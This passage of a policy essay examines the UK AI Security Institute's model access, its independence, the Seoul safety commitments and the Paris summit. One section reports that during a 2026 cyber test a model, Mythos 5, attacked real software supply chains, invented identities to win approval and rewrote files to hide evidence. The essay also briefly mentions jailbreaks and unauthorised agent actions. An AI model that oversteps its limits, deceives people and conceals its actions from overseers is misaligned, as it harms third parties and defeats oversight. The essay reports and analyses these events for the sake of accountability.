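A developer that loses or drops one examiner can also pick another. On 9 September, as the Mythos 5.1 story spread, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). An outside reviewer may do excellent work, but a company that chooses its reviewer still controls who sees the model.

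The restriction lasted a few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) described the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that Narayan had privately lobbied for the change. A British minister therefore had to lobby the US government before private companies were free to volunteer again.

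In a speech the next day, Narayan told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who replied that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Access did resume. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which went on sale in November.

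On 30 November Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, called for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks. More than three years after the first promise of early access, the government was still asking companies to be transparent, and it offered them AISI's help with evaluating their models (10 Downing Street, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*).

### Where the testers come from

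Access is of little use to a government that cannot run the tests. By Hogarth's account, the responsible department had one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and two years later it had about 100 employees in total, who came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

Several of the institute's senior recruits had worked for the developers. Geoffrey Irving, a research director and later chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had worked on governance at OpenAI. Chris Summerfield, another research director, was an Oxford professor who had worked at DeepMind. The institute opened an office in San Francisco partly to recruit there.

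It would have been hard to build such a team without hiring from the leading companies, because in 2023 few people outside them had worked on the largest models. Hiring former employees reduces the information asymmetry between government and developer, since they know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust. It also makes cultural capture possible. People who trained in a company's teams and still have friends there may share their former colleagues' assumptions about which risks matter and how far to trust a company's account. Some will want to go back to the companies, which can pay far more than the civil service.

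Conflict-of-interest rules cover only part of this. Hogarth agreed to sell his holdings in AI companies, which removed a financial motive. Britain's Business Appointment Rules let a department delay or attach conditions to a departing civil servant's outside job, for up to two years in the most senior cases. Neither measure changes what a recruit already believes. The secondments mentioned in the institute's 2024 progress report were between the British and Canadian institutes, so they raise no conflict with industry. Borrowing staff from a developer that expected them back would be much more serious.

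Irving was evidently willing to criticise the leading AI companies despite having worked at two of them. According to Butcher, he told the Guardian after leaving AISI that the companies' security was too weak to stop a hostile state from taking their models. This counts against the simplest version of the worry, but as a former official he no longer needed the companies to give him access to their models.

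AISI does not depend on the companies for money. The Indian Express reported £360 million in government funding, while Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, says AISI was awarded £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. The two totals probably cover different periods. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, receives about $10 million a year, so AISI's budget is roughly nine times as large. In late 2026 the British government announced another £500 million, but AISI will share it with programmes for cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

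Public funding protects AISI from financial pressure by companies but leaves it open to pressure from the government. The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes Britain's AI industry. Hogarth's progress report repeated the government's warning that "premature or excessively broad regulation can damage innovation". When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd, in the department's *AI Security Institute* (2025), described the institute's commitment to "rigorous, scientific research". Ministers had their own reasons for preferring a research body to a regulator, which makes it harder to attribute AISI's weakness to the companies.

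The AI Security Institute (AISI) is also a partner of the firms it examines. On its website, it describes its work as testing leading systems and "collaborating with top AI companies to improve their safety and security". For example, it has a memorandum with Google DeepMind on joint research. Joint work gives AISI's researchers knowledge they could not get from outside, but it also means they would lose more if they fell out with the companies.

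### Whether AISI holds back

AISI has nevertheless published many findings that developers would not have chosen to publicize. In May 2024 it reported that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, worked on the leading models it had tested. It identified those models only by colour, so no company had to answer for the result, but by 2026 it was naming models.

The clearest example is an accident in AISI's own laboratory in July 2026. While AISI was testing the cyber skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model tried to plant malicious code in software that other people rely on, which is known as a supply-chain attack. Its targets were real people with no part in the test. According to Eastern Eye, the model invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions and rewrote files to hide the evidence. Researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour.

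Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then rebuilt the test as a simulation to find out why this had happened. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The second finding is worse for Anthropic because it rules out an innocent misunderstanding as the full explanation. The team found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

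AISI published the investigation on 23 October, less than two weeks after the news that it had regained access. A tester afraid of losing access again might have waited. The report also embarrassed the institute, whose own test had let a model reach outsiders, so AISI was not simply blaming a company.

The White House request is a better explanation for Anthropic withholding Mythos 5.1 than a wish to punish AISI for first describing the July incident in August. AISI also reported unauthorised actions by OpenAI's agents that month, and OpenAI still gave it GPT-6 Astra before release, which makes punishment a less likely motive.

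The cyber results are more ambiguous. On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest test, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra finished in just over five hours without human help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The test network had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards.

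OpenAI replied that the public version has stricter protections against high-risk cyber requests. A developer might dislike such a result because it invites regulation, or welcome it because it shows customers that the product is extraordinarily capable. Such results show that AISI publishes alarming findings, but they are weaker evidence of its independence than the Mythos 5 investigation, which described misconduct that no company would want to advertise.

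AISI also told the prime minister in November that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. These techniques are the developers' main defence. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, which shows that ministers as well as companies influence what the public gets to read.

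All of this is good evidence that AISI can criticise the firms it depends on. It does not show how often the institute softens or drops a finding, because outsiders cannot see unpublished results. A public list of the models AISI received, with the date and type of access, would help them judge, but the government refuses to provide one.

### What legal powers would change

GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance* noted that Britain still had no AI bill in Parliament by August 2026. In the European Union, by contrast, the European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a serious risk across the Union. It can require access through the model's programming interface or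 by other technical means, including the source code.

A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. AISI has none of these powers, so it has much more reason than the Commission to worry about offending a developer.

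The Act does not, however, create a general right to test models before release. Its duties apply mainly to models that a developer places on the European market, and developers remain responsible for most of the testing before that point. Had the powers applied in March 2025, the Commission could have demanded access to Gemini 2.5 Pro after its launch and punished a refusal. But it would not necessarily have seen the model earlier than AISI, which got access voluntarily at roughly that time.

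Mythos 5.1 would have been harder still, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations and so it was probably never on the European market. TNW reported that in September 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had just begun testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks and still had no access to Mythos 5.1. ENISA does not hold the Article 92 powers, and its experience was much like AISI's.

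A British law could go further than the European one by requiring developers to submit models before release. It would work best against a company such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters and many of its staff in London. A legal duty would therefore have most clearly changed the outcome in the Gemini 2.5 Pro case. An American developer could avoid the same duty by not launching in Britain, and Parliament could not overrule an American order to keep a model in the United States.

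## The Seoul commitments and the charge of self-regulation

At Bletchley, the companies promised to let governments test new models but did not put the promise in writing. Six months later, on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to a set of written promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework would explain which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

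Nine of the companies were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The others came from Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Critics regard the commitments as self-regulation that governments presented as an international agreement. This criticism is easier to check than most, because the promises are in writing and the main one had a deadline.

### The text, clause by clause

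AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, includes the full text of the commitments as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text has an opening section followed by eight numbered clauses.

Under Clause II, each company sets its own risk thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduces it. Companies should take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments (those of the countries where they are headquartered) "as appropriate". Britain had brokered the text, but none of the 16 companies was headquartered there, unless Google DeepMind counts separately from Google.

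This freedom affects how companies define severe harm. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI defines it as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's definition is more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage, but it appears in a document that Anthropic wrote to comply with a Californian law, which uses the same figures.

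The companies also judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under clause I, they assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also consider the results of outside evaluators "as appropriate". A closing note says it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but does not assign that task to an outside body.

Clause VII requires companies to report publicly on how they carry out their promises. They may hold back information that would increase risk, or commercial secrets whose disclosure would do more harm than good, and they decide when these exceptions apply. They should still share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. Clause VIII requires them to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess their models and their compliance, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying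 so.

If a model crosses a threshold, clause IV requires the company to follow a process it has set out in advance, and to continue only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard is enough. This is the strongest promise in the text, since a company that keeps it could lose its place in the market.

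The remaining clauses cover safeguards (III), continued investment in safety (V) and internal accountability (VI). None provides for a complaint, an investigation or a penalty if a company breaks a commitment. The opening section also says that approaches under all eight clauses "may evolve", provided the companies explain the changes publicly.

### What was new

The idea of a safety framework came from outside the companies. METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, introduced it in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic adopted the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. The policy set levels of dangerous capability, and Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached one before the matching safeguards were ready.

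The British government quickly took up the idea, and its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, written before Bletchley, encouraged developers to publish their safety policies. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which scored models from low to critical in four areas of risk. The framework barred OpenAI from releasing a model that still scored high after safeguards, and from further developing one that still scored critical. Google DeepMind published its own framework four days before the Seoul summit.

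The other forerunner was a set of voluntary commitments that seven American companies made to the White House in July 2023 and eight more joined in September. Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* summarises the commitments, which covered testing before release, sharing information about risks, and cybersecurity. The opening section of the Seoul text repeats them almost item by item.

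| Seoul text | Closest earlier promise | What Seoul added |
|---|---|---|
| Opening list: simulated attacks, security, labelling of AI content, public reporting | White House commitments | Seven companies that had not made them |
| Publish a safety framework before Paris | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one | A deadline, and 13 more companies |
| I. Assess risks before release | Anthropic, OpenAI | Little |
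| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Anthropic, OpenAI | Input from home governments, "as appropriate" |
| III. Explain the safeguards | Anthropic, OpenAI | Little |
| IV. Stop if safeguards are not enough | Anthropic, OpenAI | Little for these two; a new promise for most others |
| V. Keep investing in safety | Anthropic, OpenAI | Little |
| VI. Assign responsibility inside the company | Anthropic, OpenAI | Little |
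| VII. Report on implementation | White House commitments, in part | Reports on whether a company follows its own framework |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Parts of earlier policies | A general duty to explain, even if the answer is "none" |

For the leading developers, governments mostly endorsed existing practice. OpenAI's Anna Makanju effectively acknowledged this in the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, by comparing the commitments to the framework her company had "adopted last year". The announcement's request that companies publish frameworks applied only "where they have not done so already".

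Governments did extend the practice to companies that had promised nothing similar, including Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai. This is weak support for the entry-barrier version of the charge, in which incumbents impose their own habits on rivals, because a promise without penalties is a poor barrier. The signatories also promised strong security only for *unreleased* model weights, so Meta and Mistral could sign and go on publishing theirs. The corrosive version fits better, because the leading developers gave up almost no freedom beyond what they had already given up voluntarily, and governments gave them public credit for it.

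### How many companies published

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the frameworks METR could find in early 2025, and METR later updated the total. The number of signatories rose to 20 on 7 February 2025, when Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined (MLex, 2025).

| Date | Signatories | With a published framework |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (Seoul) | 16 | 3 |
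| Early 2025 (around the Paris summit) | 20 | 11, including a draft from xAI |
| March 2025 | 20 | 12 |
| December 2025 | 20 | 12 |

The four newcomers had only a few days before the deadline, so it is fairer to judge the original 16. Ten of them had published frameworks by early 2025. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a policy for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither as a full framework. Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in the Emirates, had published nothing that qualified.

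The deadline probably had some effect, since the number of frameworks rose from three to 12 in ten months. The companies that missed it felt little pressure to catch up. Nvidia had published its framework by March 2025, but no other company published one in the next nine months. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework, more than two years after promising one.

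Some of the published frameworks also lack the strongest promise in the Seoul text. In December 2025 METR found that nine of the 12 included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Nine of the 12 set capability thresholds. Omitting these does not necessarily break the agreement, because signatories could define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk.

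### What independent graders found

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit chaired by Max Tegmark, grades leading AI companies twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts examined nine developers, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and Meta received a D+. Meta's grade had risen since the previous edition, in December 2025, while those of OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek had fallen.

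The experts also graded the safety frameworks separately:

| Company | Agreed to the Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Grade for framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |

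The two signatories without a framework, Z.ai and Mistral, received the same grades as the two companies that never signed, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Four companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had signed a separate set of Chinese commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four companies gained some credit for signing commitments, which one expert dismissed as "generic". Z.ai and Alibaba gained a little more for having dedicated safety teams.

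The experts' main complaint about the companies that did publish was over who makes the decisions. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's own Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind has not made clear which body could stop a release without the executives' agreement, and xAI has no defined decision-maker. OpenAI also told the institute that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents. Few of the frameworks set numerical thresholds, so outsiders cannot easily tell when a company ought to act.

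SaferAI, another non-profit, had reached a similar result a year earlier. It rated 12 companies and found weak or very weak risk management at all of them, according to a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute. The two results are not fully independent, because the institute uses SaferAI's criteria to assess frameworks.

The grades also call for caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for tough action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its graders share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls, and warned against "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". That warning is a fair criticism of safety frameworks in general, but it doesn't explain why Mistral promised to publish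 one. It is also easy to check whether a company has published a framework, whatever the graders think of AI.

### How the companies weakened their pledges

In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the promise to pause if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. The policy now commits the company only to consider a pause, and the decision depends partly on what its competitors are doing. The Future of Life Institute reports that one of its experts thought the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

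Anthropic's staff gave two reasons, which Gallagher describes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Evidence about a model's abilities is often ambiguous, and a pause would have been extremely expensive, so staff had a strong incentive to conclude that a model lacked those capabilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable judgements.

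This argument is serious because a promise that distorts the company's tests may leave the public worse informed than no promise. But the new policy has a similar weakness. Anthropic must now judge how its rivals' behaviour should affect its own decision to pause, and it has just as much incentive to conclude that it need not pause.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave the other reason when he told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". A simple game with invented payoffs illustrates the problem. Suppose several developers would each gain 3 if they all paused and 1 if none did. A developer that paused alone would gain 0, and one that raced while the others paused would gain 4. Each does better by racing, whatever the others do, so they all race and gain 1, although they would all prefer 3.

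A rule that binds every developer would get them to 3. Kaplan's argument is therefore a reason to give up a promise made alone, but also a reason to want a law, at least one that covers the main competitors. The Future of Life Institute notes that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on rivals in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None specified what would trigger the pause or who would decide when it ended.

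In July 2024, two months after Seoul, the policy researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted Anthropic's retreat. They wrote that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because the investors and suppliers who pay for training would not accept promises that reduced their returns. They were right about the pledge, but that doesn't mean the company lost all restraint. Two months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's ability to attack software. Outsiders have less reason to count on such restraint, though, when a company hasn't promised it.

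The new policy also adds a requirement for Anthropic to publish reports on the risks of its systems every three to six months, whether or not it is releasing a model, and a provision for outside review of those reports. The institute's experts still rated the policy the most detailed of the frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. Because the policy changes so often, a reader needs to know which version applied on a given date.

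Other developers weakened their pledges too. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind has effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Meta has also backed away from its promise to stop developing any model that reached its critical threshold and that it could not make safe.

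Gallagher describes three further disputes about whether companies followed the rules they still had:

- **xAI** adopted a limit in August 2025, under which it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply to a model for coding. A later model scored 49%.
- **OpenAI** classed its GPT-5.3-Codex model as high-risk for cybersecurity in February 2026. Two outside critics said its framework then required extra safeguards against a model acting contrary to its instructions. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work alone for long periods.
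- **Google** released an improved version of its Deep Think mode the same month. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material improvement, but the company first said that the old ones still applied, and later that it had carried out additional ones.

Gallagher's organisation campaigns on these issues, and the companies have an answer in each case. xAI's is the weakest, because it had set a numerical limit and the model was well over it. The OpenAI dispute is about what a sentence that OpenAI wrote means, and no outside body had the authority to settle the dispute before the model went on sale.

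It is also unclear whether the retreats broke the Seoul commitments. In Clause IV, companies explicitly promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot reduce. But the opening section allows companies to change their approach under every clause if they explain why, and Anthropic did explain its change. A critic could answer that this lets companies change their methods but not abandon the promise. Both interpretations are reasonable, and the governments that announced the commitments appointed nobody to choose between them.

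### A substitute for law, or a first draft of one

On the more damaging reading, the commitments gave governments a reason not to legislate. In May 2024 Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, and a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). A year later Tegmark concluded that "self-regulation simply isn't working" and called for binding standards like those for medicines and aircraft (Future of Life Institute, *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*).

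The British reply shows that an official could use the commitments to avoid a question about law. It doesn't show that Britain would otherwise have passed one, because the government had already decided against an early AI statute 14 months before Seoul. The commitments also didn't stop the European Union from legislating. Its member states gave final approval to the AI Act on the same day the companies made their promises. But that law had been under negotiation since 2021, so it is weak evidence about places where legislators had not yet started work on one.

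Defenders reply that governments could not have agreed on anything stronger. No treaty bound the United States, China and the Emirates to common AI rules, but companies from all three accepted the same text. The governments themselves promised even less at Seoul. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* says they aimed to develop proposals on severe risks before the Paris summit. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* shows that the organisation was consulting experts and the public about thresholds when several developers had already published theirs.

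Some supporters expected law to follow. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought they would lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". He was partly right, because California, New York and the European Union later built rules around published safety frameworks.

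The two readings are compatible, because a voluntary promise can delay a law and then shape it. Gallagher argues that this happened, and that legislators, who could pass something only by working with the industry's approach, added legal force but left the content and the checking to the companies. The policy analyst Dean Ball thinks this flexibility may be a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to write good technical standards. Gallagher accepts that point but contrasts the arrangement with company accounting in the United States, where an independent board, rather than the audited companies, writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision.

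Drafts of the Seoul text would be the most direct evidence for deciding between these readings. If officials asked for outside verification or thresholds set by governments, and the companies refused, the gaps in clauses I and II would be the result of industry influence. If officials never asked, the governments would be more responsible for the gaps. The British government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for the most powerful models but had introduced no bill two years later. Its internal papers could show whether the voluntary commitments were part of the reason for the delay.

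The companies' later conduct is also relevant. A company that saw the commitments as a step towards law would probably support bills that make the same promises compulsory, while one that wanted a substitute for law would probably cite the commitments as a reason to reject such bills.

The content of the laws matters as much as their number. A law that adds outside checks and minimum standards goes beyond what the companies offered at Seoul. But if a law only requires companies to follow their own documents, they have a reason to promise less. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher says the new document is much thinner and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. The pause pledge was in the voluntary policy, so Anthropic could remove it in February 2026 without breaking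 a legal obligation.

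## The Paris summit and the use of the capture charge against safety rules

The companies were due to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, but safety was no longer the summit's main subject. In his first speech abroad as US vice president, JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He then used the charge of regulatory capture as a reason to distrust safety rules.

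In 2023 mostly scientists and campaigners made that charge, and they could only try to persuade governments, whereas Vance spoke for a government that could act on it. *Devoid of any meaning* (Davies, 2025) reports that the Trump administration had already rescinded earlier American initiatives on AI safety in January 2025, calling them obstacles to innovation.

### Vance's argument

According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance said that those demanding the most aggressive regulation were "very often the people who already have an incumbent advantage in the market". When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, he said, leaders should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the incumbent.

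Anyone worried about capture should ask that question, but Vance had already answered it earlier in the speech, when he said that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents". His reasoning seems to be that incumbents request only safety rules that benefit them, and that whatever benefits them harms everyone else. Neither inference is reliable. A company may ask for a rule because its managers fear an accident or expect a worse rule if they stay silent, and a rule that helps an incumbent can still be worth having.

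Vance did describe how regulation can hurt small firms. He said the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, left them with endless compliance costs, and that some had blocked European users. This is the usual fixed-cost argument, and it is reasonable.

Vance's other examples were of rules that burden large companies. He complained that the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online content, weighed on "many of our most productive tech companies". He also said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on US technology firms with international operations. The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. In the same speech, Vance treated regulation both as a favour to big companies and as an attack on them. A particular rule can be either, but if a company's request for a rule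 counts against the rule, the company's opposition should count in the rule's favour, and Vance did not apply that reasoning to the Digital Services Act.

Vance may well have been sincere about market power. Newsquawk's *US VP Vance says we are trying to lower interest rates* summarises other remarks in which he said that the biggest AI risk was a "hyper-monopolist" influencing government, and that Washington must be willing to use antitrust law. Antitrust law would address that risk directly, without governments having to give up safety rules.

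Some of Vance's supporters took his question as an accusation. *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally*, an opinion piece in From the New World, praised the passage and alleged "collusion" by leading AI companies in spreading fears of extinction.

### Which companies wanted what

In February 2025 Anthropic was the frontier developer asking most clearly for safety rules. In its statement on the summit, it said governments should "enforce the transparency" of companies' safety plans. It also wanted governments to help measure dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, including through outside evaluators. It did not ask for licensing or for limits on open-weight models.

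Anthropic had published a safety plan in 2023, so a requirement to publish one would have added little work for it, while a new developer would have had to write one. Vance's suspicion therefore has some basis, but having to write and publish a document is a low barrier to entry.

Another of Anthropic's requests fits the entry-barrier version better. The company wanted governments to give much more attention to "governing the supply chain of AI", including chips and the equipment for making them, so that democracies would stay ahead. Restricting chip exports would hold back Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek, whose cheap model had unsettled the American companies the month before. Security is also a serious argument for such controls. Vance agreed with Anthropic here and promised to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities", but he didn't apply his test for incumbents to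 that policy.

Larger companies were mostly asking for less regulation. A week before the summit, Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the company would not sign the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose models as it stood. OpenAI had proposed licensing in 2023, but in March 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*, people at the summit described a worrying push towards deregulation by politicians and key industry figures.

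Many of those who wanted stricter rules were not companies. Before the summit, Amnesty International (2025) urged governments not to be "swayed by corporate interests" and called for AI regulation that respects human rights. Vance's generalisation fits Altman's 2023 Senate testimony better than it fits the industry in 2025.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI partly so that people would take his views on policy more seriously, was in Paris for a side event. In *Emergency blog post*, he agreed with Vance that governments should be wary of industry capture, but objected that large technology companies were not the only ones warning of serious risks in the near future. He pointed to a new international scientific report, which he thought "well-protected from industry capture". He added that company leaders had little incentive to raise the alarm under the new administration,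 yet some still did.

The second objection is strongest when a company's warnings irritate the government it depends on for contracts and permits. It is weaker when the company mainly warns investors or customers, who may take talk of catastrophe as proof that the product is powerful.

### How safety lost its place on the agenda

The word "safety" had disappeared from the summits' titles before Vance took office. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the meetings as the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit, the AI Seoul Summit and the AI Action Summit. The organisers of the Paris summit divided the work into five themes: AI in public services, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Some side events dealt with loss of control over frontier models, according to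 CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

In Davies' account, the main event resembled a technology fair, with corporate parties and a DJ. President Emmanuel Macron advertised France's plentiful electricity by contrasting Donald Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" with his own, "plug, baby, plug". Fox Business' *France, Europe attempt to flex tech muscles at Paris AI summit* reported that he also announced €109 billion of investment in AI infrastructure. Up to €50 billion of it was for a joint data-centre campus with the United Arab Emirates.

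The final statement still mentioned safety, as one item in a long list. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists its priorities, which included making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", avoiding market concentration, and making AI sustainable. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada also favoured open AI models, within each country's rules. The Bletchley Declaration had not mentioned market power. The largest closed developers would hardly have added the points about market concentration or open models if they had controlled the Paris text.

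The statement was not binding. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Davies that when so many countries draft a text together, they often end up with "platitudes". On fundamental rights, she said, the signatories had "just committed to talking more", though she was more positive about a planned observatory of AI's energy use.

Business Standard counted 58 countries among the signatories, plus the European Union and the African Union, while HRD counted 64 signatories in all. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. The American government gave no specific reason, although Vance's warning about excessive regulation suggests one. According to Newsday, a British spokesman said the text had not sufficiently addressed "broader questions around national security" and denied that Britain was following the United States. If both governments meant what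 they said, the United States thought the summit was too inclined to regulate, while Britain thought it had done too little about danger.

Several people who rarely agree with one another were disappointed by the summit:

- **Dario Amodei** called it a "missed opportunity" and wanted the next summit to concentrate on the risks of AI, its economic effects and the lead of democracies.
- **Max Tegmark** of the Future of Life Institute said the declaration was weak and ignored security threats. CSIS reports that his institute had urged countries not to sign it.
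- **David Leslie**, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, said it did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms". He also wanted more discussion of poorer countries' access to computing power.
- **Access Now**, a digital rights group, said the summit had failed to centre human rights or the people whom AI harms.

Tegmark and Amodei wanted more on catastrophic risk, while Leslie and Access Now were more concerned with existing harms. If catastrophic risk had been the main obstacle to discussing present harms at Bletchley, as the distraction argument holds, attention to those harms should have grown when the organisers moved catastrophe off the main stage in Paris. It grew a little, since work and public services had their own themes. But *AI Summit*, by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, described an event dominated by investment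 announcements and an uncritical embrace of AI's potential. One summit cannot settle the question, because the American government and the technology had also changed, but it suggests that catastrophic risk is not the only topic that draws attention away from present harms.

### What the change means for the charge of 2023

In 2023 critics claimed that companies had used fear to take over the summits' agenda. If so, the companies should have been able to keep that agenda in place, or at least to penalize governments for dropping it. Fifteen months after Bletchley, the French government gave safety a lower priority, and Amodei could do little more than complain. Anthropic's requests for enforced transparency and outside measurement did not affect the result.

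A critic can reply that the industry also gained from the change. The companies got a showcase, a host eager to build data centres, and an American vice president arguing against regulation. Fortune (2025) had reported that Altman, Hassabis, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and Arthur Mensch of Mistral would attend. On this account, the companies never cared about catastrophe itself. They invoked it while doing so brought them voluntary commitments, and dropped the subject when governments began to offer money and light rules instead.

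The corrosive version of the charge can fit the Paris summit in this way, but a gain for companies does not show that they influenced the outcome. The critic would need evidence that companies asked the French government to change the summit's theme, or that they persuaded the US government to oppose regulation it would otherwise have favoured.

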